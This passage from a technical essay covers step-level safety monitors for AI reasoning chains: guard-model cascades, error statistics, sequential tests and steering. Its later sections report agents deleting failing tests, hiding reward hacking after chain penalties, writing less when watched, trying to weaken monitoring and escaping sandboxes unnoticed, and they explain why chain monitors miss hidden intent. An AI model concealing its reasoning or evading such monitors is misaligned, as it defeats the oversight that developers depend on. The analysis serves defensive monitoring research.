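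*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to decide whether a small or a larger guard model should handle each case. The small guard is Llama-Guard-3-1B, and the larger one is either Llama-Guard-3-8B or Granite-Guardian-3-8B. A learned router can in principle send on a case that the small guard gets confidently wrong, which a rule that sends on only cases with uncertain scores would miss.

The results below come from two of the test sets and are recalculated from the share of unsafe items each system caught and the share of its flags that were correct. Both columns count errors per 100 unsafe items, so the false alarm figures are not false positive rates.

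| System | Set A: misses | Set A: false alarms | Set B: misses | Set B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 31.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B alone | 34.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| Routed to Llama-Guard-3-8B | 31.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3-8B alone | 7.8 | 28.3 | 21.6 | 14.3 |
| Routed to Granite-Guardian-3-8B | 13.0 | about 15 | 12.7 | 21.7 |

On set A, the larger guard Llama-Guard-3-8B missed slightly more than the small guard but raised only a third as many false alarms. Routing uncertain cases to it removed most of the false alarms and left the misses almost unchanged. The other larger guard, Granite-Guardian-3-8B, missed far less than the small guard but raised almost twice as many false alarms. Routing to it removed more than half of the misses and left the number of false alarms about the same. An operator who adds a larger model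 to reduce misses may therefore reduce only false alarms, depending on the model.

On set B, both routed systems missed fewer unsafe items than either of the guards they combined. This is possible only if the two guards make different mistakes and the router has some ability to pick the guard that is right. The routed systems took between a third and a half of the larger guard's running time on set B, and about half on set A. They still took more than twice as long as the small guard.

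A learned router needs labeled cases that both models have judged. It also has to be retrained when either model changes, because it predicts how the two compare. A band needs only the first model's scores and two thresholds, so it is easier to maintain, even if it is worse at choosing which cases to send to the stronger model.

### Auditing what the monitor passed

Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal traffic has three automated layers above the activation probes: a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The reviewer has to work from text, which for a reasoning model can include the chain of thought.

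Each layer that can close a case can miss unsafe ones, so adding layers increases the total missed. If each of four layers wrongly closed 5% of the unsafe cases that reached it, 18.5% of all unsafe cases would never reach a human reviewer. More layers are worthwhile if they spare reviewers enough false alarms.

OpenAI says its evaluations of the system include tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, but a random audit of activity that the monitor passed can find incidents that nobody noticed.

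Suppose an operator reviews a random 5% of unflagged activity and finds three cases of misbehaviour. The estimate for all unflagged activity is then 3 / 0.05 = 60 cases, but because the audit found so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. If the monitor caught 140 genuine cases in the same period, its estimated miss rate would be 30% (60 out of 200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 56%.

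Reviewing 20% of the activity and finding 12 cases would give the same estimate of 60, with an interval from about 35 to 100, but would take four times the work of reviewing 5%. Finding no cases in a 5% sample is only mildly reassuring, because even if there were 58 undetected cases, the sample would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

Reviewers' mistakes get multiplied too. If they review 1,000 items and wrongly report one in 500, they will produce about two false reports, which add 40 to the estimate if each report counts for 20. A second person can easily recheck the few reported items. Cases that the reviewers miss are harder to correct for, especially if the reviewer is a language model that tends to miss the same cases as the monitor.

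In a cascade, sampling separately from the steps the first scorer passed and those the second model cleared helps the operator see which stage to improve. In the worked example with 10,000 steps, the first scorer passes 8,420, of which five are unsafe, and the second model clears about 1,164, of which six are unsafe. A reviewer would therefore find one unsafe step in every 1,684 from the first group and one in every 194 from the second. A 5% sample of both groups would turn up only about one unsafe step for every 20,000 steps monitored, so at this volume the operator would have to collect results over a long period.

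Reviewing a larger share of the unflagged steps that scored close to the threshold can make the estimate of missed unsafe steps more precise, if most of the misses are there. Suppose 60 of 100,000 unflagged steps are unsafe, and 5,000 of the 100,000 scored close to the threshold. A simple random sample of 5% estimates the number of unsafe steps with a standard error of about 34. If 50 of the 60 are close to the threshold, splitting the same 5,000 reviews equally between the close steps and the rest reduces the standard error to about 20. If none of the 60 are close to the threshold, the same split raises it to about 47, because half the reviews go to steps that contain no misses.

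## From errors on single steps to errors on whole chains

The cascade in the worked example wrongly flags only 3.3% of safe steps. But if any flag stops the chain and the errors are independent, it will stop 29% of harmless chains with ten steps and 85% of those with 56 steps, about the average number of sentences in a HarmThoughts chain.

### How false alarms accumulate

A harmless chain gets through only if the monitor passes every step. If the monitor wrongly flags each safe step with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the false positive rate for chains of *n* safe steps is:

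chain rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| False positive rate per step | 10 steps | 56 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 43% | 87% |
| 3.3% | 29% | 85% | 99.9% |

To stop no more than 1% of harmless 56-step chains, the monitor could flag only about one safe step in 5,600. Checking every step increases false alarms on whole chains but reduces misses, because each step is another chance to flag the chain. A monitor that misses 40% of unsafe steps will miss all three unsafe steps in a chain only 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

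In practice, errors within a chain are rarely independent, because its steps share a topic and a style. If a monitor falsely flags 1% of steps and each chain has 56 steps, the share of chains with at least one false alarm can range from 1%, if the monitor flags every step in 1% of chains and none in the rest, to 56%, if no chain gets more than one false alarm.

For example, suppose a tenth of harmless chains are about medicine or security, and the monitor wrongly flags 9.1% of their steps but only 0.1% of steps in other chains. The overall step rate is still 1%, but the chain rate is about 15% instead of 43%. People with harmless questions about medicine or security are worse off, though, because the monitor stops more than 99% of their chains. Correlated errors also make the monitor miss more unsafe chains. If a phrasing that gets one unsafe step past the scorer works on every step, the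 monitor misses 40% of chains with three unsafe steps instead of 6.4%.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) measured how much false-alarm rates on whole solutions vary between monitors. Three leading models answered hard physics questions with 237 solutions in numbered steps. Eight language models, one of which had also written solutions, acted as monitors and looked for the first false step. In one test, each monitor received the solution one step at a time, and flagging any step counted as flagging the whole solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the 130 solutions that contained no error, while Fable 5 flagged 3.3%. If false alarms were independent across a ten-step chain, those figures would correspond to false-alarm rates of about 16% and 0.3% per step.

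The monitors also judged complete solutions in a single pass. Their average false positive rate, calculated from the published averages, was about 34% on complete solutions and 35% step by step, so false alarms accumulated mostly in the weaker monitors. The average miss rate was higher step by step (42% versus 38%), even though checking each step gave the monitors more chances to notice an error. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in several ways, including whether the monitor can see later steps and the conclusion.

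### The Reasoning Safety Monitor on correct chains

The Reasoning Safety Monitor from Wang and colleagues halts the model at the first flagged step, so its false positive rates for whole chains already include any accumulation of false alarms across steps. It interrupted 2.07% of correct chains from ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions, and 5.75% of those from BIG-Bench Mistake. The percentages for all the monitors in the comparison match whole numbers of chains out of 193 for ProcessBench and 348 for BIG-Bench Mistake, so these two rates probably represent 4 and 20 false alarms. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.6% to 5% and 4% to 9%.

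If the BIG-Bench chains had ten steps each and the errors were independent, a chain rate of 5.75% would imply this step rate:

1 − (1 − 0.0575)^(1/10) = 0.0059

The false alarm rate is about 0.6% per safe step, or one in 170. The same calculation for ProcessBench gives 0.2%. At these rates, the monitor would interrupt 28% and 11% of correct 56-step chains, respectively. A low false positive rate on short chains is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on long ones.

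Wang and colleagues also tested whether monitoring changed the accuracy of two models on school maths (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

| Monitor | GPT-4o, GSM8K | GPT-4o, MMLU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.60% | 82.33% | 76.20% | 85.00% |
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | 91.60% | 82.67% | 78.00% | 82.33% |
| Process reward model | 89.20% | 72.33% | 71.00% | 66.67% |
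| SelfCheck | 91.60% | 78.67% | 79.80% | 80.67% |
| Fact-checking prompt | 92.40% | 81.67% | 77.80% | 79.67% |

The Reasoning Safety Monitor's largest effect was a loss of 2.67 points on MMLU. The MMLU scores all match a whole number of correct answers out of 300, so the loss is eight questions and could easily be due to chance.

The bottom row is odd because the fact-checking prompt flagged 84% of correct chains on ProcessBench, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher with it than with no monitor. If every flag had prevented the model from answering, accuracy would have fallen sharply. Presumably the model could still answer after an interruption, either by trying again or by using the unfinished chain. The false positive rates are more relevant than this table for an operator who plans to refuse an answer after any flag.

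DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 14% less time on GSM8K with the Reasoning Safety Monitor than without it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to halting faulty chains early. The process reward model increased the time by 7%. Because the monitor checks each step while the model writes the next, Wang and colleagues expect the slowest single check to determine the added delay. The monitor saved the most time during attacks that trap a model in endless reasoning. It cut the running time under one such attack, Deadlock, from over 428 seconds to under 4.

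### Rules for combining step scores

Stopping at the first score below a threshold gives the same verdict as comparing the chain's lowest score with that threshold. Other rules let good steps compensate for bad ones. *VersaPRM* describes three common choices for process reward models: the lowest score, the average and the last score. Others multiply the scores or take their geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product, for *n* steps).

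These three invented chains show how much the choice matters:

| Chain | Lowest | Average | Product | Geometric mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 0.95, one in the middle at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 56 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Only the lowest score singles out the chain with the dangerous step. The average is higher for that chain than for the one with ten mildly doubtful steps, and an attacker could raise it further by adding harmless text. The product falls as chains get longer, so the long harmless chain gets only 0.32.

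Research on maths solutions suggests that the best rule for combining step scores depends on the scorer. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the lowest score clearly beat averages for judging whether steps were valid. Averages did slightly better for judging redundancy, perhaps because those scores were noisier and averaging cancels some noise. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the average slightly ahead of the lowest score but adopted the lowest anyway, because one error invalidates a proof. The same reasoning applies to harmful content, since adding harmless sentences around a dangerous instruction doesn't make it safe.

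The last score works better than the lowest score or the product when each score is an estimate of the chance that the chain will reach the right answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), it beat both, contrary to earlier work. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that some process reward models produce such estimates, so the last one already reflects the whole chain, and multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. But a safety monitor that waits for the last score can't intervene before the chain is finished.

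A running total retains some information from earlier steps. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tests one that adds the length of the current run of correct steps after each correct step and subtracts 1 after each incorrect one. A perfect ten-step chain scores 55 points before rescaling. A single error reduces the total to 24 if it occurs at step 6, but only to 44 if it occurs at step 10. That difference makes little sense for harmful content, because a dangerous last step can do as much damage as one in the middle.

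### Sequential tests

A running total can also come with a guaranteed error rate. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. After each observation, the test updates the ratio of how likely the observations so far would be if the chain were unsafe to how likely they would be if it were safe.

Suppose a scorer flags 30% of the steps in unsafe chains and 2% of those in safe ones, independently of one another. The ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.71. Wald's test stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits:

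upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the tolerated false positive rate for chains and β is the tolerated false negative rate. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. One flag at the start raises the ratio to 15, which isn't enough to stop the chain, but a second raises it to 225. The test keeps collecting evidence while the ratio is between the limits, so this range works like an uncertain band, with the next step as the second check.

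After nine unflagged steps, the ratio falls to 0.048 and the test classifies the chain as safe. A live monitor can't stop there, because step ten might be dangerous. It can drop the lower limit and set the upper limit to 1/α = 20. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for chains of any length. In safe chains the ratio averages 1, even if the test can stop at any step. If more than 5% of safe chains reached 20, stopping each one there would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is a contradiction.

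However, unflagged steps lower the ratio, so the monitor may need more flags later. After nine unflagged steps, for example, two flags in a row raise the ratio only to about 11, so the monitor needs a third. This works when evidence accumulates gradually, but it is risky when a single step can contain everything a user needs to cause harm.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, adapted sequential testing to AI systems that work in steps, with the aim of predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Their method doesn't assume that step scores are independent. It takes past chains with known outcomes and trains a small classifier for each step number, which uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability, *g*, that the final answer will be right. If π is the overall share of right answers, the ratio is:

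*M* = (1 − *g*) / *g* × π / (1 − π)

For example, if 60% of chains end in a right answer and *g* falls to 0.10, *M* is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. Because *M* is an estimate, a limit of 1/α no longer guarantees a false positive rate of at most α. The researchers therefore set aside some successful chains, record the highest *M* each one reached, and choose a limit that few of them exceeded. With the paper's settings, this takes at least 116 successful chains for a 5% false positive rate and 765 for a 1% rate.

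The table shows results for a question-answering system with a tolerated false positive rate of 40%.

| Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.40 | 60% | 84% |
| Use one limit on raw scores, chosen from past chains | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Recalibrating the raw scores didn't reliably keep false alarms within the tolerated rate, because each step is another chance for a chain's score to fall below the limit. On maths problems with a tolerated rate of 30%, E-valuator flagged failing chains after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. A 30% false-alarm rate is far too high for a safety monitor on ordinary traffic.

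Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a single threshold can do about as well. They raise an alarm at the first score below it and choose the threshold using whole chains. Suppose an operator has 500 safe chains and tolerates false alarms on 5%. One version of the method requires:

(500 / 501) × share of safe chains flagged + 1 / 501 ≤ 0.05

The operator can therefore raise the threshold until the monitor flags 24 of the 500 chains. This accounts for how errors accumulate and correlate across steps without a formula for either, because both effects are already present in the calibration chains.

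Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors on maths solutions, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and individual harmful responses. E-valuator caught more failures on the conversations, and the single threshold caught more on the individual responses. The single threshold also raised its correct alarms earlier, which seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues. This may be partly because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over failures that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 50 failures 40% of the way through, and a second catches the same 50 at the same point and another 30 at the 90% mark. The second monitor is better, but its average delay is longer.

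The scorer mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful responses with a scorer trained to detect harm in partial responses, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard on the conversations. The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms, but it then produces more false alarms.

These guarantees hold only if new chains resemble the calibration chains, and an attacker will try to make them differ. The guarantees also cover only the average over all safe chains, so a monitor could stop no more than 5% of safe chains overall but still stop most of those about medicine.

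### Stopping, rewriting or steering

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the monitor does next. If it stops the chain, the user loses the answer. If it rewrites the step, the user usually still gets an answer, and in SFCoT's test a language model rated those responses much higher than responses from chains the system had cut off. A lighter option is to let the model continue but steer it in a safer direction, either by adding a short phrase to the chain or, as in *Chain of Risk*, by changing the model's activations.

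The earlier cost example gave a miss a penalty of 100 and a false alarm that stops the chain a penalty of 10. Suppose that steering a safe chain costs only 1 and that steering corrects 90% of unsafe ones. For a step with a probability *p* of being unsafe, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100*p* | 42 |
| Steer | 10*p* + (1 − *p*) | 4.8 |
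| Stop | 10(1 − *p*) | 5.8 |

Steering has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.01 and 0.47, a range that covers much of the uncertain band. The step about hinge screws, with a *p* of 0.42, falls inside this range. Steering also reduces the harm from accumulated false alarms. With a 1% step rate, 43% of harmless 56-step chains would still get at least one false alarm, but a false alarm would add a few unnecessary words instead of depriving the user of an answer.

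### Steering the first few steps

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested steering on six open-weight reasoning models that accept images and text. Their system, SafeThink, uses the guard model Llama-Guard-3 to score the chain after each new step, from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It keeps the step if the score is 0 or higher, with no uncertain band around that cutoff. Otherwise it discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again, sampling three candidates.

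They chose the threshold after comparing guard scores with GPT-4's safety judgments on 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts. The share of responses judged safe rose steeply as scores approached 0 and levelled off at about 90% for scores above 0. A stricter threshold would therefore have raised that share only slightly, but GPT-4 still judged about one in ten of the responses that passed to be unsafe.

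GPT-4 suggested short corrections, and the phrase was chosen by comparing how well each one worked. "Wait, think again" failed, so the phrase's explicit mention of safety seems to matter. Resampling without a phrase also failed. On three models, even the safest of 20 alternative steps scored below the threshold, whereas two samples were enough with the phrase.

The main tests used JailbreakV-28K, which is also the source of SFCoT's prompts, and Hades, which pairs harmful requests with related images. The table gives attack success rates.

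| Model | JailbreakV-28K: undefended | JailbreakV-28K: SafeThink | Hades: undefended | Hades: SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 50.62% | 10.36% | 69.07% | 5.65% |
| OpenVLThinker | 45.69% | 1.12% | 66.67% | 2.18% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 20.38% | 4.39% | 28.67% | 2.22% |
| Vision-R1 | 41.84% | 3.56% | 61.96% | 8.35% |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.33% | 5.74% | 66.80% | 6.00% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 42.21% | 6.57% | 26.85% | 2.04% |

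The 1.12% for OpenVLThinker looks like a mistake, because the twelve results behind it average 2.28%. The improvement is still very large. Results on two other sets of attacks were similar. On FigStep, which puts harmful requests into images as text, OpenVLThinker's rate fell from 49.2% to 4.4%. On MM-SafetyBench, Vision-R1's fell from 59.64% to 2.84%. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with a Qwen guard made little difference.

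The measure is strict because an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the chain or answer of any of three responses to a prompt. However, the researchers chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks, and the attacks didn't adapt to SafeThink.

Steering also did better than defences that shorten the reasoning or always begin it with a sentence about safety. The table shows averages across models for attack success on JailbreakV-28K and accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths questions with images.

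| Defence | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| No reasoning | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Minimal reasoning | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

SafeThink barely changed accuracy, and it increased response times by 1% to 7% across the five models in the timing test. But when the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, R1-Onevision's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% and LlamaV-o1's from 64.7% to 60.5%, apparently because false alarms triggered steering that disrupted their reasoning. MathVista questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so SafeThink might interfere more with harmless questions about medicine or security.

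Ghosal and colleagues also tested steering only the first few steps. On three pairings of a model with a benchmark, steering the first one to three steps produced most of the drop in attack success, and steering later steps added little. They suggest that a model forms its plan early, so a chain that starts safely tends to stay safe. Checking only the first three steps would also limit false alarms, since a 1% false-alarm rate per step would give a rate of about 3% per chain. But in these attacks the harmful request was present from the start. If a chain turns dangerous only at step 30, for instance after a coding agent reads a malicious file, a monitor that has already stopped checking can't steer it.

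## What written reasoning does not show

SafeThink and the other step monitors can react only to what a model writes. If the model has a bad plan that doesn't appear in its written reasoning, a monitor can score every step correctly and still miss it.

The coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program could write any of these three chains before the deletion. The scores are invented examples of what a monitor that looks for intent to misbehave might output.

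| What the model writes | Safety score | Relation to the real plan |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't fix this bug, so I'll delete the test." | 0.04 | States it |
| "Tidy up the test folder." | 0.97 | Leaves it out |
| "This test is out of date and should go." | 0.93 | Replaces it with a better-sounding reason |

Tidying a folder and removing an outdated test are normal, so the high scores are fair given the text. But they are far above any sensible uncertain band, so they never trigger a second check. Extending the band up to 1 wouldn't help much, because rewordings of "Tidy up the test folder" would score about the same, and a stronger model given the same text would probably agree with the first model.

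Suppose that a share *u* of bad chains contain no sign of the problem, and that the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest. Its total miss rate is:

misses = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

If *u* is 30% and *m* is 10%, the monitor misses 37% of bad chains, and a perfect scorer would still miss 30%. The first stage of a cascade also sets a minimum miss rate, but a better first scorer can lower it. No scorer that reads only the chain can lower *u*. Calibration doesn't help either. If 1% of chains about tidying a folder hide a deletion, 0.99 is the correct score for all of them, including the 1%.

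Researchers call a chain unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what led to the answer. Earlier studies cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable* found chains that omitted influences on the answer or justified a decision after the fact. The paper suggests this happens because training shapes the chain to help the model earn rewards, not to support monitoring. Information useful only for monitoring can therefore disappear without lowering the model's reward.

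### How much models can do without writing

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures.

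In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and planning to misbehave is different from solving a maths problem. Still, a model might not have to write out a plan in its chain of thought if the plan needs less reasoning than those problems.

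In a 2026 OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has had only its initial training on large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a perplexity of about 2.8, while four probabilities of 0.5 give a perplexity of 2.

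This is awkward for developers because initial training is meant to lower perplexity. draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the same relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on all leading developers to publish their own figures. The correlation between models can have other causes, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. For an operator, the cause hardly matters if the next model has lower perplexity and is harder to monitor.

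Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. One reason Korbak and colleagues gave in 2025 for expecting chains to be informative was that a long series of dependent inferences has to pass through the text. Looping would weaken that reason, because with more loops a model can make more of those inferences before it writes anything.

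### How well models control what they write

A model could also write out most of its reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. In March 2026 there was good evidence that models were bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of chains. They often wrote in the chain that they were failing to comply, but still did not comply afterward.

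Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) cut the score to less than a tenth of its earlier value. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers acknowledged that testing whether a model can follow a user's instruction is only a stand-in for testing whether a model with bad goals of its own could hide them.

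Newer results are less comforting. When the AI Security Institute asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. That conflicts with the March result for reinforcement learning, so the effect of reinforcement learning presumably depends on what the training rewards.

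Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chains of thought than any newer model, and that nobody noticed at its release because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet. A low score for one company's models is therefore weak evidence about another's.

Models' ability to leave something out on request doesn't show how often they do it unasked, which the institute's test doesn't measure. Other findings provide slightly more evidence. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A step monitor doesn't flag missing steps, so to detect shortened reasoning,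 an operator would have to compare chain lengths with those for similar tasks.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. But in the most worrying episodes that 凤凰网科技 describes, OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their reasoning revealed these attempts. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its recorded reasoning.

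### When the score becomes a training penalty

An obvious use for a good step monitor is to include its scores in training and penalise the model for unsafe steps. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), adding a chain monitor to the reward for coding agents. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

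The reason is easiest to see from the rewards. Suppose a coding task pays 1 point for passing the tests, and a shortcut passes them as reliably as an honest solution would, with less effort. If the monitor takes away 1 point whenever the chain mentions a shortcut, a model that can't find the honest solution has three options:

| Behaviour | Tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
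| Take the shortcut and mention it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the behaviour with the highest total. The penalty is attached to the wording, so changing the wording is enough to avoid it.

Google ran into this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) says that a penalty for shortcuts in that run also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, terms related to reward hacking (earning the reward through a shortcut) became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

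The 61% is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts, or in the number that the model admitted to. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the chain | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

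On this estimate, the number of shortcuts mentioned in the chains fell by only about 10%, while the number not mentioned roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. A perfect monitor of written reasoning would have missed at least 36.4% of the shortcuts, up from 11.2%.

Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty on the chain of thought, where hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent throughout. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which could have happened anyway as the model learned what its tests rewarded.

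*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that in earlier experiments, training pressure on the chain made it less readable in some settings but not in others, and proposes a framework for predicting which settings are dangerous. Conflict between the reward for the answer and the reward for the chain seems important. A maths tutor model rewarded for right answers and for showing its working, for example, can earn both rewards honestly, so it has no reason to hide its reasoning.

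Training without any penalty on the chain can also change how informative it is. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the early stages of reinforcement learning sometimes make chains more informative, but that the effect depends heavily on the training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a chain stays informative just because training didn't use a monitor.

### Monitoring without training on the scores

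Stopping a chain, rewriting a step or steering the model doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn from the monitor. But these methods still select for text that looks safe. Suppose 60% of a model's possible next steps are harmless, 30% state a shortcut openly and 10% take one without mentioning it. If a monitor rejects the openly stated shortcuts and resamples until a step passes, about 86% of accepted steps will be harmless and 14% will contain hidden shortcuts. The hidden share rises from 10% to 14%, but the total share of shortcuts falls from 40% to 14%, which is a good trade. On the next prompt, the model starts again from the original mix.

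If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the steps that passed, the mix itself shifts towards 86% and 14%. Open shortcuts become rare, so the monitor finds few of them, and a clean result becomes weak evidence that the model isn't taking shortcuts. Filtering training data by chain scores changes the model in the same direction as a penalty would, but less strongly. An operator who buys a model and adds a step monitor doesn't have this problem unless the flagged chains go back to the developer as training data.

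OpenAI has committed not to apply this pressure directly to the chains of its leading reasoning models, and Google gives its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise written reasoning. The pressure can still arise indirectly. For example, if a team tries ten training recipes and keeps the one whose chains trigger the fewest alarms, it may have picked the model that behaves best or the one that writes least about behaving badly.

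### Harmful content, actions and activations

These limits matter less for a monitor that looks for harmful content, because dangerous instructions have to be written down before anyone can follow them. If they appear only in the answer, as in the *Half-Life 2* escape, an answer filter can still catch them, but the operator loses the early warning and some context that would have made the answer easier to judge. A content monitor like SFCoT's can therefore keep much of its value even if chains become less faithful. This argument doesn't cover agents, which can do damage through actions without writing anything that a content filter would recognise.

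Intent is much harder to detect without an honest chain of thought. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. The deleted test is such a case. A monitor that checks actions would see the deletion but would have to find out separately whether the test was really out of date.

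Tests by the AI Security Institute give some idea of how well a monitor works when it sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

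The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. If every other run counted as an attempt, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which fits the institute's view that monitoring remains useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. The institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

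*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, so losing the chain would still make monitoring worse. A chain monitor and an action monitor work best together if they fail on different cases. Suppose a chain monitor misses 40% of bad runs and an action monitor misses 45%. If their misses are independent, only 18% of bad runs get past both. If the model hides its reasoning mainly in runs where its actions also look ordinary, up to 40% could get past both.

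One clear advantage of activation probes is that activations exist whether or not the model writes anything down. However, developers usually train probes on labels that a person or a language model assigned after reading the text. This training data contains few examples of hidden reasoning correctly labelled as hidden, so a probe may learn to recognise the same signs that the text already shows. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, uses no other methods that look inside the model, and very probably won't be able to rely on chains for their present purpose in a year. The second claim doesn't match OpenAI's description of its monitoring system, which includes activation probes. The forecast may still be right, because those probes may not be able to replace the chain.

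### Training chains to be more informative

Developers could also try to make chains of thought reveal more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents a method that uses no labels and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

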